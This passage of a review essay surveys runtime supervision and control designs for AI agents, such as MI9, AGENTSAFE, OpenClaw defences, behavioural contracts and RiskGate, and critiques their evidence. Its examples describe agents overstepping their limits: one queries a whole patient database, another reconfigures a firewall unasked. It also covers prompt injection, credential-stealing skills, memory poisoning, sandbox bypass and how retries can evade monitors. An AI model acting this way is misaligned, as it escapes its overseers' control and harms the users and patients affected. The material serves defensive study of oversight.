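Before deployment, the hospital lists everything the agent can do and links each capability to a risk. Access to patient records, for instance, carries the risk that a summary will leak identifying details. This register determines the agent's permissions, which let it read records but not alter them or issue prescriptions. It also determines which actions need a clinician's approval, such as a change to a treatment plan, and what pre-release tests should cover.

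In operation, the agent stops summarising the assigned record and begins to send repeated queries across the whole database. Several components could respond:

- A conformance rule allows only the records of patients assigned to the requesting clinician and blocks queries about anyone else.
- Drift detection compares the agent's current goal with its declared one, halts the queries and flags them for review.
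- A fallback mode lets the agent go on summarising charts it has authority to see, but stops it from issuing new queries.
- Investigators reconstruct the incident from a signed log that links prompts, plans, tool calls and results.
- The incident then feeds into improvements to the safeguards and tests.

Khan and colleagues use the example to illustrate drift detection, but a working access rule would block the first improper query, before there is any pattern to detect. Drift detection becomes important when the rule is too broad. For example, a clinician might be responsible for a whole ward, and the agent might read every chart on it after a question about one patient.

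AGENTSAFE contains an agent through increasingly severe measures: slowing its tool calls, pausing it, cutting off its access to sensitive resources, and finally using a permanent kill switch. "Guardian agents", which may be fixed rules or trained models, monitor the agent in parallel so that oversight does not depend on its own reports. The framework also divides responsibility among people. In the hospital, clinicians approve diagnostic output, the IT department is responsible for the guardrails, and compliance officers advise on data access.

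Khan and colleagues want containment to have measurable guarantees. They suggest that a hospital might require its system to halt any unauthorised access to records within 200 milliseconds, with at least 99.9 per cent reliability. To be 95 per cent confident that the system met this target, the hospital would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The proposed test bank has 50 to 100 scenarios, and 100 trials without a failure would support a reliability of only about 97 per cent. Repeating each scenario many times would provide more evidence, but only about the situations in the bank.

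### Five layers around OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people instruct through messaging apps. It can load skills written by strangers, keep memory between sessions and run commands with extensive privileges, so attackers have many ways to attack it. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence with one layer for each of five lifecycle stages. They use "lifecycle" to mean the steps from start-up to action while the agent is operating, so all five stages fit inside what Chen and colleagues call deployment and operation.

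| Stage | Example of what can go wrong | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | A skill contains hidden malicious code | Program analysis and signature checks before the skill loads; a record of approved settings |
| Input | A web page contains commands that the agent mistakes for its user's instructions, an attack called prompt injection | Lower priority for outside text; a small model that flags passages containing commands |
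| Inference | A false rule enters long-term memory, or the original instructions fade during a long run | Checks before the agent saves anything to memory; restorable checkpoints; comparison with a frozen copy of the instructions |
| Decision | The plan no longer serves the request | Rules that no plan may break; an independent model that compares the plan with the request |
| Execution | A command damages the computer or sends out private data | Restrictions in the operating system; reversible actions where possible; human approval for irreversible ones |

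The decision layer matters even without an attacker. In one case from Deng and colleagues, a user asked for a basic security check, and the agent went on to change the firewall and restart services. Each tool call had a plausible justification, but together the calls made the system inaccessible.

Deng and colleagues say that the layers prevent an attacker from compromising the system through a single point of failure, but their coverage table lists only one layer for ten of its 15 threats and at most two for the rest. For example, only the inference layer protects against memory poisoning. Later layers may still limit the harm, because a poisoned memory does no outside damage until the agent acts on it.

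The defence also assumes that the agent's core software, the hardware, the operating system, standard cryptography, the model's weights and the system that runs the model can be trusted. The defence's last layer needs strong isolation, yet Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers bypassed OpenClaw's existing sandbox, the isolated environment meant to confine its actions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), which reviews other defences for OpenClaw, finds that most protect only partially against hijacked instructions and bad judgement, because they rely mainly on heuristics.

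### From registration to retirement in a hospital

A hospital may have bought so many agents from different vendors that nobody knows who is responsible for them all. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, design a scheme for this problem. A discharge-planning agent would pass through it as follows:

1. **Registration.** The hospital records a named owner, the agent's clinical scope and a digital identity of its own.
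2. **Authorisation.** A policy engine checks each action, and a memory layer limits the patient data the agent can see and how long it keeps them. A mediation layer settles conflicts between agents, so the discharge-planning agent cannot override a medication-safety agent while a clinical risk is unresolved.
3. **Updates.** Changes go through a control process. The hospital also tracks the share of agents whose policy, model, prompt or configuration departs from the approved baseline.
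4. **Retirement.** Every agent has an expiry date. When it retires, the system revokes its credentials automatically and keeps its decision logs.

Because of the expiry date, a forgotten agent should lose its authority by default. That suits a scheduling assistant, but a hospital would need ample warning before a sepsis monitor expired.

Prakash and colleagues propose seven indicators for managers, including the number of agents without an active owner and the time it takes to revoke credentials. Their revocation targets are loose, since the second of four maturity levels allows a median of 14 days and the top level allows 48 hours. A median also doesn't show how long the slowest revocations take.

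No data exist from hospitals that use the scheme, so Prakash and colleagues simulated it. Incidents fell by 56 to 63 per cent compared with no governance, but the researchers chose the failure and detection rates themselves. They assumed detection rates of 78 to 92 per cent for the full scheme and 25 to 50 per cent for a simpler one based on general risk-management guidance, so the ranking of the two follows largely from the inputs. The simulation is more useful for exposing weak points. When adoption stalled partway, the incident rate was 0.186 per agent per month instead of 0.111. When the central control system failed, incidents rose to about 2.8 times their usual rate.

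### Where the designs agree and what they neglect

The table uses the stages from Chen and colleagues' survey and adds retirement. Wang and colleagues state their assumptions about trust, as do Deng and colleagues. The trust assumptions listed for AGENTSAFE and the healthcare scheme are inferred from how the designs work.

| | MI9 | AGENTSAFE | Five-layer OpenClaw defence | Healthcare scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
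| Stages covered | Deployment and operation | Deployment and operation, with some maintenance through updated tests | Deployment and operation | Deployment, operation, maintenance and retirement |
| What the supervisor observes | Goals, plans, memory use, tool calls, messages between agents | Goals, plans, tool calls, confidence scores, results | Skills, incoming text, memory changes, plans, system commands | Ownership, permissions, configuration, tool calls, access to patient data |
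| Who judges | Fixed rules and statistical tests, with human review | Policy rules, guardian agents and human reviewers | Program analysis, rules, verifier models and human reviewers | A policy engine, supervisor agents and accountable staff |
| What it can stop | New plans, chosen tools, or all outside effects | Single calls, access to resources, or the whole agent | A skill, an input, a memory change, a plan or a command | An action, an agent or its credentials |
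| What must be trustworthy | The event log and the ability to pause the agent | The risk register, guardian agents and signing keys | The agent's core, host system, cryptography and model weights | The registry and central control system |

All four designs can intervene before an action takes effect. Each also narrows the agent's permissions, records its behaviour and sends some decisions to a person. Behavioural contracts and RiskGate, the design in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), also operate while the agent is running. *Always-On Agents* likewise finds that the most sophisticated controls in the wider literature apply close to the moment of action.

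Creation receives the least attention, because the designs mostly take the model as given. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) explicitly governs what an agent may do, not how the model behaves. In this design, an agent that has read confidential material may lose the right to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. If one agent delegates to another, the second can use only permissions that everyone in the chain holds. These limits restrict what a badly trained model can do without correcting its underlying behaviour.

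Updates and retirement also get little attention. A model update complicates MI9's drift detection, because a new model may legitimately use tools in a different pattern. Keeping the old model's baseline could then trigger many alerts, but replacing it would remove the reference point just when the agent had changed most. *Recursive Governance* (2026) includes its own form of drift detection and procedures for changing a model version or a prompt. Of the four main designs, only the healthcare scheme makes removing an agent's access at the end of its job central.

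### Blueprints and working systems

The main objection to these architectures is that many are only designs, whose parts nobody has tested together. Several papers acknowledge this. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) presents neither an implementation nor experimental results. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) has no completed runtime, and *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) sets out an evaluation plan that has not been carried out.

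Testing each layer separately would not show how well the layers work together, because that depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose that five layers each miss 20 per cent of attacks and every layer examines every attack. If their errors are independent, about 3 attacks in 10,000 get past all five. If all five miss the same attacks, 20 per cent get through. If each layer also wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable actions, and these errors are independent, nearly 10 per cent of acceptable actions would trigger at least one alarm.

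The parts can also interfere with each other. If MI9 takes away some of the trading agent's tools, the agent's pattern of tool use will change, and the drift detector may flag the change as further drift. A careful implementation could allow for this, but the problem would be easy to miss if each part were tested separately.

Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, call a governance specification "an assertion" if nobody has tried it on a hard task. They tested part of their own framework by adding a long operating procedure to the prompts of agents doing healthcare administration. With Claude Opus 4.8, success on requests for prior authorisation of treatment rose from 24 to 40 per cent. Several other models gained nothing or did worse on some tasks. One weaker model completed 4 of 20 tasks instead of 2 when given a single sentence telling it to check that its changes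 had been saved. The samples are very small, and the experiment measured only task completion. It also used instructions in place of a separate supervisor. The results still give some reason to doubt that more governance always improves an agent's work.

The designers answer the objection in different ways. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on synthetic logs, which they defend as a way to study failures that seldom appear in real logs, and they agree that tests in live systems must follow. Khan and colleagues call AGENTSAFE a blueprint. They offer a validation plan with measures such as the share of prompt injections blocked, but no results. Prakash and colleagues call for pilots in hospitals. Tallam built and measured the core of the policy engine, which reaches decisions in a few millionths of a second, and plans to test the full system with live agents next.

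*AgentWard* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a working prototype in which five layers run as extensions to OpenClaw and share their warnings. The layers are similar to those in the five-layer OpenClaw defence, which came from an overlapping team. In one case study, a skill with a harmless description contained hidden instructions to steal credentials. The initialisation layer detected the mismatch, but the evidence might not have justified blocking the skill, so it passed on a warning. When the agent's plan for a routine programming task began to involve a sensitive file, the decision layer took the warning into account and flagged the plan as going beyond the user's request. The execution layer, which had tightened the agent's permissions because of the accumulated risk, then blocked the attempt to access the file.

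The prototype is simpler than the design in *Taming OpenClaw*. For example, its execution layer looks for known patterns of dangerous commands, and its decision layer uses a language model as a judge. The prototype does show that several layers can exchange information inside a running agent, which answers part of the objection. But Zhang and colleagues report no overall miss rate or false alarm rate, and both of their case studies involve the kind of attack they designed the layers to catch.

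## What can be proved about a supervised agent

A prototype shows that a design worked on the cases tried. A proof could also cover untested runs, which matters because small failure rates add up over long runs. Suppose an agent has a 0.99 probability of following its rules at each step, independently of the other steps. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a breach is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, it could break a rule only about once in 1,950 steps.

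*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses this calculation to argue that agents need formal contracts. The result depends heavily on the steps being independent. With a 1 per cent failure rate per step, as many as 99 in 100 runs could be clean if the failures all fell in the same few runs, perhaps because the agent misread the task at the start, but none would be clean if every 100-step run contained exactly one failure. Zhao and colleagues found that failed runs usually go wrong within the first few steps, so later errors probably depend on earlier ones. The 37 per cent figure is therefore best read as an illustration of scale.

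### Hard rules, soft rules and recovery

Bhardwaj's contract lists conditions that must hold before the agent starts, rules about its state, rules about its actions, and recovery steps. A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, but the agent may violate a soft rule if it returns to compliance soon enough. For the financial-advice agent in his experiments, the hard rules forbid leaking personal data and trading without authority, while the soft rules cover matters such as a professional tone.

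Since a language model's output varies from run to run, the contract makes a promise about probabilities. An agent satisfies it at level (p, δ, k) if both of these statements hold:

- With probability at least p, the agent obeys every hard rule at every step of the session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, that share recovers to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

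A violation becomes more likely as an agent takes more steps, but recovery can repair some violations. Let q be the chance of compliance at each step, r the chance that recovery repairs a violation, and T the number of steps. Bhardwaj shows that the chance of repairing every violation is at least 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r). With q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100, that chance is at least 95 per cent.

Bhardwaj presents this as a rise from 37 to 95 per cent, but 37 per cent is the chance of committing no violation, and 95 per cent is the chance of recovering from any that occur. An agent can rewrite an unprofessional reply but cannot take back a published password. Bhardwaj also says that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay, but only his bound decays linearly. Under the same assumptions, the exact probability, [1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)]^T, still decays exponentially, though more slowly, and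 falls to 37 per cent at 2,000 steps.

### The drift bound

Bhardwaj's main theorem concerns drift. He gives the agent a drift score D, where 0 means that its behaviour matches an approved baseline and 1 is the maximum, and assumes that the score changes over time according to this equation:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent naturally drifts, γ is the strength of the contract's correction, and σ scales the random fluctuations, which come from a continuous random walk W. Correction grows with drift, so the two forces balance when D equals α/γ. If α, γ and σ are positive constants and the equation holds, the theorem states that:

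- D settles into a normal distribution with mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ).
- Once it has settled, the probability that D exceeds its mean by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²).
- The effect of the starting point fades exponentially, and faster when γ is larger.

With a drift rate α of 0.02 and a correction strength γ of 0.2, for example, the average drift score settles at 0.1. Bhardwaj highlights the condition γ > α, which keeps the average below 1. This guarantees very little, because the score can't exceed 1 by definition. The guarantee is useful only when γ is many times larger than α.

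The equation describes the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, whose mathematics is standard. The result depends mainly on the assumption that a supervised agent follows this process, with a steady pull back towards the baseline that strengthens as the agent strays. A deployed agent may not behave this way. A model update can change its behaviour overnight, and a corrective prompt may fix the problem completely or do nothing. In Bhardwaj's software, the default response to a soft violation is only a notification, so there is little reason to expect any pull unless the operator adds a corrective step.

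His experiments give the theorem limited support. In sessions of 12 turns, the drift score of GPT-5.2 stayed near 0.083 for the first eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the last. The other three models also drifted more in the second half. Bhardwaj takes these results as confirmation because all the scores stayed below his alert threshold, but a score that is still rising at the end of a session is not evidence that drift will level off. Sessions without a contract had no drift score, so there is no baseline for judging whether contracts reduced drift.

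Bhardwaj ran a more direct test by removing parts of the contract. If correction keeps drift low, drift should rise without the recovery mechanism, but each of the four models had the same average score to three decimal places with and without it. The score was also the same when he removed every rule, which is odd because it partly measures how many rules the agent breaks. He concludes that drift monitoring works independently of the rules. The result does not support the theorem's account of what keeps drift low.

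Bhardwaj's central experiment compared agents with and without contracts, using seven models and 420 sessions. In the contract condition, he put the rules in the agent's prompt and re-prompted the agent after soft violations. These sessions averaged 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations, depending on the model, against 0 to 0.3 in sessions without a contract. He argues that the contract made hidden violations visible, but when he ran the same evaluator over recordings of the sessions without a contract, he found almost none. Either the contract made the agents worse at following the soft rules, or the violation counts in the two conditions did not measure the same thing.

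The average hard-compliance score, which is the share of hard rules obeyed, rose slightly from 0.961 to 0.973. This score can be high even when breaches are common. Mistral Large 3 with a contract, for example, scored 0.882 but averaged 4.23 hard violations per six-turn session. The software logged those violations without trying to correct them.

### Enforcing a rule and certifying how often it holds

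Logging, blocking and measuring are easy to confuse when they are all called contracts. Enforcement acts on the run in progress. For example, a gate that refuses to delete release branches can protect them however often the model tries. Certification estimates how often the agent will meet its contract across many runs. An agent with a perfect gate could still fail most of its tasks, and a certificate of 99 per cent reliability does not block the runs that break the contract.

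*Bounded Loops* (2026) explains why enforcement can't replace certification. A runtime monitor checks only the run it observes, so its result can't establish anything about all the runs the agent might produce. The check may also be wrong, particularly if someone wrote it by hand for an unusual kind of output, so the operator also needs to measure the monitor's errors. The paper's design assumes nothing about the agent. Its contract is a condition on the agent's output, and a component that the agent cannot reach checks whether the output meets that condition.

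*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) develops certificates for systems of several agents. The earlier paper multiplied the success rates of the agents and of the handoffs between them. For a chain of five agents that each meet their contract 95 per cent of the time, with four handoffs that each succeed 98 per cent of the time, this gives 71 per cent. The multiplication assumes that, after a successful handoff, the next agent's success doesn't depend on what happened inside the previous one.

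The new paper tests that assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent passed work to another. Fixed rules, rather than a model, scored the results. When both agents ran the same model (mistral-small-24b), both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. If each agent failed independently on 39 per cent of tasks (roughly the rate that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured for agents sharing a model), that share would be 24 per cent.

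Part of the overlap may come from the second agent inheriting bad work. But giving that agent a different model weakened the association significantly, so a shared model also seems to contribute. Choosing the two models from different vendors made no further significant difference.

When agents tend to fail on the same tasks, assuming that their failures are independent underestimates the success rate of a chain in which every agent must succeed, but overestimates the safety of an arrangement in which one agent exists to catch another's mistakes. At the failure rate and overlap above, both agents would fail on about 37 per cent of tasks, rather than the 15 per cent expected under independence.

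Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore calculate a certificate that allows for any pattern of dependence. For a system with four stages, it works like this:

1. Each task produces one of 16 possible patterns of success and failure across the stages.
2. The researchers measure how often each stage succeeds, and how often pairs and triples of stages succeed on the same task. They put a confidence interval around each figure.
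3. An optimisation method called linear programming considers every set of probabilities for the 16 patterns that fits those intervals.
4. The certificate is the lowest probability, among all those sets, that all four stages succeed.

On four-stage data, measuring single stages and pairs gave a certified minimum success rate of 25 per cent, and adding triples raised it to 41 per cent. Measuring more combinations helps because it rules out some of the worst cases. If all that was known was that each of the four stages succeeds on 75 per cent of tasks, the guaranteed minimum would be zero, because each stage could fail on a different quarter of the tasks. An operator that has run the whole system from end to end can skip this procedure and calculate a lower confidence limit from the share of successful runs.

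The theorem guarantees that, at the chosen confidence level, the certified minimum does not exceed the true success rate. It removes the assumption that agents fail independently but still assumes that tasks are independent and come from the same distribution. These assumptions often fail in deployment. A wrong note in the repository agent's memory can spoil several nights' work, and the mix of tasks can change from month to month.

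Another version lets a team check the results continuously and stop at any time, without assuming that tasks are independent. Either way, a certificate covers only the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that produced the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that it does not carry over to an upgraded model, so an operator would need new evidence after each update.

### Turning a rule about order into a monitor

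Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, concentrate on enforcement. Their system, ContrAgent, checks rules about the order of an agent's tool calls, much as MI9's finite-state machines do. An operator writes each rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". The rule "confirm after every refund" becomes:

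always (refund → eventually confirmation)

ContrAgent compiles the rule into a small automaton that starts with no confirmation pending. A refund moves the automaton to a state in which a confirmation is pending, and a confirmation moves it back. If the session ends with a confirmation still pending, the agent has violated the rule. This version of the rule accepts two refunds followed by a single confirmation, so an operator who wants one confirmation per refund needs a stricter version.

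The gate can't block a violation of this rule while the agent is working, because the agent could always confirm later. By contrast, a refund without approval permanently breaks the rule "Get approval before every refund," so ContrAgent can refuse the call before any money moves. Rules of this kind are safety properties, meaning every violation becomes certain at some definite point in the run. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety properties, checking during a run and checking the completed record find the same violations, provided the contract's assumptions about the environment hold.

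A deadline would turn the confirmation rule into a safety property. If the agent must confirm within three actions, the gate can block a third action that isn't a confirmation. The gate still cannot make the agent confirm, so the agent could stop working and leave the customer waiting.

Each contract also separates what the agent must do from what its environment must provide. A refund contract might assume that the company's policy service supplies valid authorisation data. If the service fails, ContrAgent records a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. During a run, ContrAgent blocks once either an assumption or an obligation of the agent has permanently failed.

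Besides blocking, a supervisor can respond to a violation with increasingly strong measures, as in Bhardwaj's contracts: a corrective prompt, less autonomy, referral to a person, and finally the end of the session. If ContrAgent's gate were combined with these measures, it could respond to a refused refund by directing the agent to request approval, and it could refer repeated refusals to a manager. But Bhardwaj tries recovery only on soft rules, so an operator would have to add these responses for hard rules.

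Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks covering both live blocking and checks of recorded runs. They report that it was competitive with model judges, trained classifiers and existing guardrails, and that each check was orders of magnitude faster. Being competitive does not necessarily mean having a lower miss rate. ContrAgent always gives the same verdict on the same record, which model judges may not do, but that verdict can still be wrong if the rule is wrong. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with a company, Sponsio Labs, so independent tests would be useful.

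The guarantee depends on the automaton being able to observe the relevant facts. ContrAgent tests observable features, including which tool the agent called, whether an argument matches a pattern, what permissions the caller has, and how many calls came before. These tests work well for a refund tool with separate fields for the customer and the amount. An agent with a command line is harder to check, because it could run a script that deletes a branch without the word "delete" appearing in the command. Rules about a tool's result can be checked only after the action has taken place.

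### Estimating risk that no single action reveals

Some harm comes from actions that look acceptable one at a time. Five transfers of $4,800 to the same account might each pass a bank's checks, yet together they could be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* proposes RiskGate for such cases. Its argument is that a supervisor must estimate the risk it can't see in the action itself, and should allow an action x only if:

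S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε, where B(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)

S(x) estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, based mainly on its past behaviour, and ε is a safety margin. B(x) is meant to be a cautious estimate of unobserved risk. U(x) covers drift from normal behaviour, SB(x) covers unequal treatment of different groups, and RG(x) covers harmful sequences such as the five transfers.

The paper presents this inequality as a design principle rather than a proved result. It also offers the three-part division of risk as a conjecture and says deceptive behaviour by a model might need another term. RiskGate combines the agent's distance from three limits, on drift, fairness and stability, into an index from −1 to 1 instead of calculating the inequality directly. It uses a separate yes-or-no check for harmful sequences.

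From the inequality the paper derives three required properties, with a proposition claiming that each is necessary:

- **Monitoring.** The supervisor must keep statistics across many requests. Without them, the proposition says, it cannot estimate any of the three kinds of risk.
- **Anticipation.** The supervisor must forecast when the agent will cross a limit. Otherwise it cannot prevent crossings in areas where actions have immediate consequences.
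- **Monotonic restriction.** The supervisor may tighten its limits automatically but never loosen them. Otherwise an attacker could induce it to relax a limit and make a drifting agent appear safe.

The last point follows from RiskGate's definition of the safety margin as (limit − drift)/limit. With drift of 0.4 and a limit of 0.5, the margin is 0.2. If an attacker gets the limit raised to 1, the margin becomes 0.6 although the agent hasn't changed. The drawback of forbidding such increases is that an over-tightened system stays that way until a person intervenes.

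The paper acknowledges that all three propositions apply only to supervisors that estimate capacity and unobserved risk separately. Within that framework, the case for monitoring is strong, since nobody can measure a change over time without a record of the past. The case for anticipation is weaker, because a gate that holds every transfer for human approval can prevent a bad one without forecasting anything. In the paper's example of suspicious transfers, the index stays in its safe region throughout, and a pattern-matching component blocks the final transfer.

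RiskGate forecasts when its index will reach zero by extending a straight line through recent values. If the index is 0.6 and falling by 0.017 a second, it will reach zero in about 35 seconds. However, because the index is a weighted average, it can stay positive after the agent has crossed one of the limits. With margins of −0.1 for drift, 0.8 for fairness and 0.9 for stability, RiskGate's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an index of 0.37, even though the agent has already crossed the drift limit. The paper calls the resulting overestimate of the remaining time "conservative", but overestimating is the unsafe error for an early warning. Separate warning zones for each limit partly address this problem.

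The main theorem is that RiskGate always has a permitted response that keeps the system within its limits or in controlled shutdown. This is true because shutdown is always permitted. The result assumes that a stopped agent is safe, which may not hold for an agent like the one in MI9's trading example. The paper does not prove that tightening the limits can keep an agent safe without a shutdown.

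RiskGate also has no quantitative evaluation so far. The claim that an agent without this kind of supervision will cross a limit within hundreds of operations rests partly on Rath's simulations. The component that learns the thresholds penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly, which conflicts with the stated aim of preferring false alarms to missed violations.

### Combining monitors

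Ng and colleagues want the harness to prevent dangerous actions through several mechanisms, including sandboxes and permission gates. If every gate in such a combination examines every action, any gate can block it, and no gate can reverse another's block, the system allows only the actions that all the gates allow. RiskGate's pipeline has this structure, so adding a stage can restrict the agent further but never give it more freedom.

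The combined miss rate therefore can't exceed the lowest miss rate of any single gate. The combined false alarm rate is at least the highest false alarm rate of any single gate and at most the sum of all their false alarm rates. These bounds hold even if the gates' errors aren't independent.

How much a second gate helps depends on how often both gates miss the same harmful actions. Two gates that each miss 20 per cent of harmful actions would together miss 4 per cent if their errors were independent. If their misses overlapped as much as the same-model failures that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, they would together miss about 19 per cent, and the second gate would add almost nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues studied agents carrying out tasks, so their result may not apply to reviewers, but it is a good reason to test two gates together before relying on both.

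The result also treats the agent's actions as a fixed list, but a real agent can try something else when blocked. If the pair of gates misses 4 per cent of harmful attempts and an agent makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 56 per cent. A supervisor that restricts or pauses the agent after several blocks would reduce this risk.

Another limit is that the paper proves RiskGate's guarantee only for checks that run one after another. Deployed systems often process many requests at once and change settings while they run. Two transfers could both pass a spending check before either appears in the running total.

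### When no single party can be held accountable

Even if every agent keeps its own contract, the group may cause harm that nobody's contract covers. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for groups of people and agents working together. Earlier work on behavioural contracts covers how to control an agent, while this theorem concerns whether a given arrangement of people and agents makes accountability possible. Under the theorem, contracts with individual agents can enforce compliance until the group passes a threshold, after which contracts that place responsibility on individual parties are not sufficient.

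For example, in a loan decision, one agent might gather information, another assess the risk, and a third recommend a decision, before a manager approves a short summary. Each might follow its instructions, yet the applicant could still be unjustly refused. Tightening any one contract would not necessarily prevent this, because the fault could lie in how the parts interact.

The theorem depends on its formal model of the group, especially on where the threshold falls. A company could apply it only after working out which side of the threshold its own arrangement is on. The problem seems unlikely to apply to a single agent with a clear owner, such as the repository agent, and more likely to apply to a large network of agents from different vendors.

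Society would still have a remedy if the threshold were crossed. A law can make an operator liable for harm whether or not anyone can trace it to a particular decision, and a company can agree in advance to answer for the whole system. Either arrangement determines who must pay or explain, but the operator would still need some way to monitor the group as a whole to prevent the harm.

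## Tests on simulated workflows and constructed cases

The proofs depend on assumptions about how agents fail, and checking those assumptions requires examples of failure. Designers without a live deployment to observe have had to create their own by asking language models to write failures, programming failures into simulations, and planting errors in invented documents.

### MI9 on written scenarios

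Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios from industries such as finance and pharmaceuticals, 362 of which contained no attack. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote governance logs showing what each supervision system had noticed and done. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the logs by fixed rules, with the labels hidden from it.

Wang and colleagues point out that MI9's own checks follow rules and need no language model, but their description doesn't make clear how much of the logs those rules produced. If Gemini wrote MI9's responses as well as the situations, the scores partly reflect how well Gemini could simulate MI9.

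Both rival systems paired Open Policy Agent, a general rule engine, with an existing telemetry source. One used OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording software activity, and the other used LangSmith, a commercial tracing platform for language-model applications.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
| Violations preceded by a warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
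| Attempted violations stopped | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| False alarms as a share of all detections | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0% |

MI9 detected almost every violation but stopped only 58 per cent of them. If the miss rate counted all violations that were not stopped, it would be about 42 per cent, not 0.2 per cent. That is still a large improvement on the other two systems, at least in these scenarios.

The comparison favoured MI9 in two ways. Wang and colleagues tuned MI9 for deployment but left the other two systems on their public default settings. The logs also used MI9's own event format, including goal changes and memory reads that neither of them could interpret. The gap in results shows mainly that a monitor can't flag events it doesn't receive. This supports collecting richer telemetry, as MI9 does, but only for agents that expose such events.

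Wang and colleagues also report MI9's false alarm rate as 0.0121 in a row labelled as a percentage, which probably means 1.21 per cent. They calculate the rate by dividing false alarms by all detections instead of by all harmless scenarios. If MI9 raised one alarm for nearly every one of the 671 attack scenarios, it would have raised about eight false alarms over the 362 harmless ones, a rate of 2.3 per cent.

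The test gives little evidence about agents that go wrong without an attacker. More than half of the harmful scenarios (353 of 671) involved extracting a model's training data, corrupting its data or disguising inputs to evade it. Only 42 involved reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, and gradual drift had no category of its own.

### Drift in 847 simulated workflows

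Testing for drift requires a long history, which short scenarios do not provide. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated 847 workflows in which several agents shared a task: 412 in business automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance. The median workflow had 127 interactions, and the longest had 1,847. Rath based the simulated agents on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

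To measure drift, Rath took the first 20 interactions of each workflow as a baseline and calculated an Agent Stability Index over windows of 50 interactions:

ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B

C stands for the consistency of responses, T for tool use, I for coordination between agents, and B for behavioural boundaries such as output length and how often people intervene. Each letter is the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. Human intervention therefore has a weight of only 0.067 in the index. If people had to correct every interaction but nothing else changed, the index would still be about 0.93, which Rath would count as stable.

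In the simulation, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and half of these drops came between 52 and 114 interactions. Workflows with an index below 0.70 succeeded on 50.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 87.3 per cent for those above 0.85.

These numbers are properties of the simulation, so an operator cannot use them to predict when a real agent will run into trouble. Rath does not publish the equations that make its agents drift or those that link drift to failed tasks. The onset of drift depends on how fast the simulated index declines and where the threshold is set. Early in the workflows, the index fell by about 0.08 per 50 interactions. At that pace, an index starting at 0.94, as in Rath's control group, would cross 0.85 after about 56 interactions and 0.75, the threshold that Rath's own method sets for detecting drift, after about 119.

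The evidence for some of the reported harm is also circular. Human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task in drifted workflows, but intervention is one of the measures used to classify a workflow as drifted.

Rath tried three remedies, each on 50 simulated workflows with 50 matched controls:

| Remedy | How it works | Claimed drift reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Memory consolidation | Every 50 turns, a summarising agent condenses the last 100 interactions | 51.9% |
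| Drift-aware routing | The router prefers stable agents and resets those that drift | 63.0% |
| Behavioural anchoring | The prompt gives examples of the agent's early work, with more examples as drift grows | 70.4% |
| All three together | | 81.5% |

The percentages describe changes in the index. Without any remedies, the index fell from 0.94 to 0.67 over 200 interactions, a loss of 0.27. With all three remedies, it ended 0.22 higher, at 0.89, which is 81.5 per cent of that loss (0.22/0.27). In the conclusion, Rath calls the gains a reduction in errors, but the calculation does not count errors.

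Anchoring was almost bound to do well, because it makes an agent's later behaviour resemble its early behaviour, which is what the index measures. If the agent misread its task at the start, as Zhao and colleagues found in many failed runs, anchoring might preserve the mistake while the agent still scored well on the index.

Later researchers can easily mistake these results for measurements. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* describes Rath's workflows as simulated but cites them under the heading "Anchoring to observed data" to support a claim about how quickly real agents cross their limits. It also lists Rath's percentages beside the matching parts of RiskGate, with a note that they are not measurements of RiskGate.

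The simulation's results are best treated as hypotheses, one of which is that tests shorter than 50 turns miss most drift. A team could check this by running real agents for several hundred interactions and scoring their work against independent answers.

### Audits of 120 fictional companies

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran a working but unfinished agent system on invented data. The system carried out an audit procedure that looks for bills a company owed but did not record. Each of 120 fictional manufacturers had ten related documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. For 100 of the companies, the researchers also made a copy of the documents with one planted error, such as a wrong total or an impossible date. That gave 220 runs.

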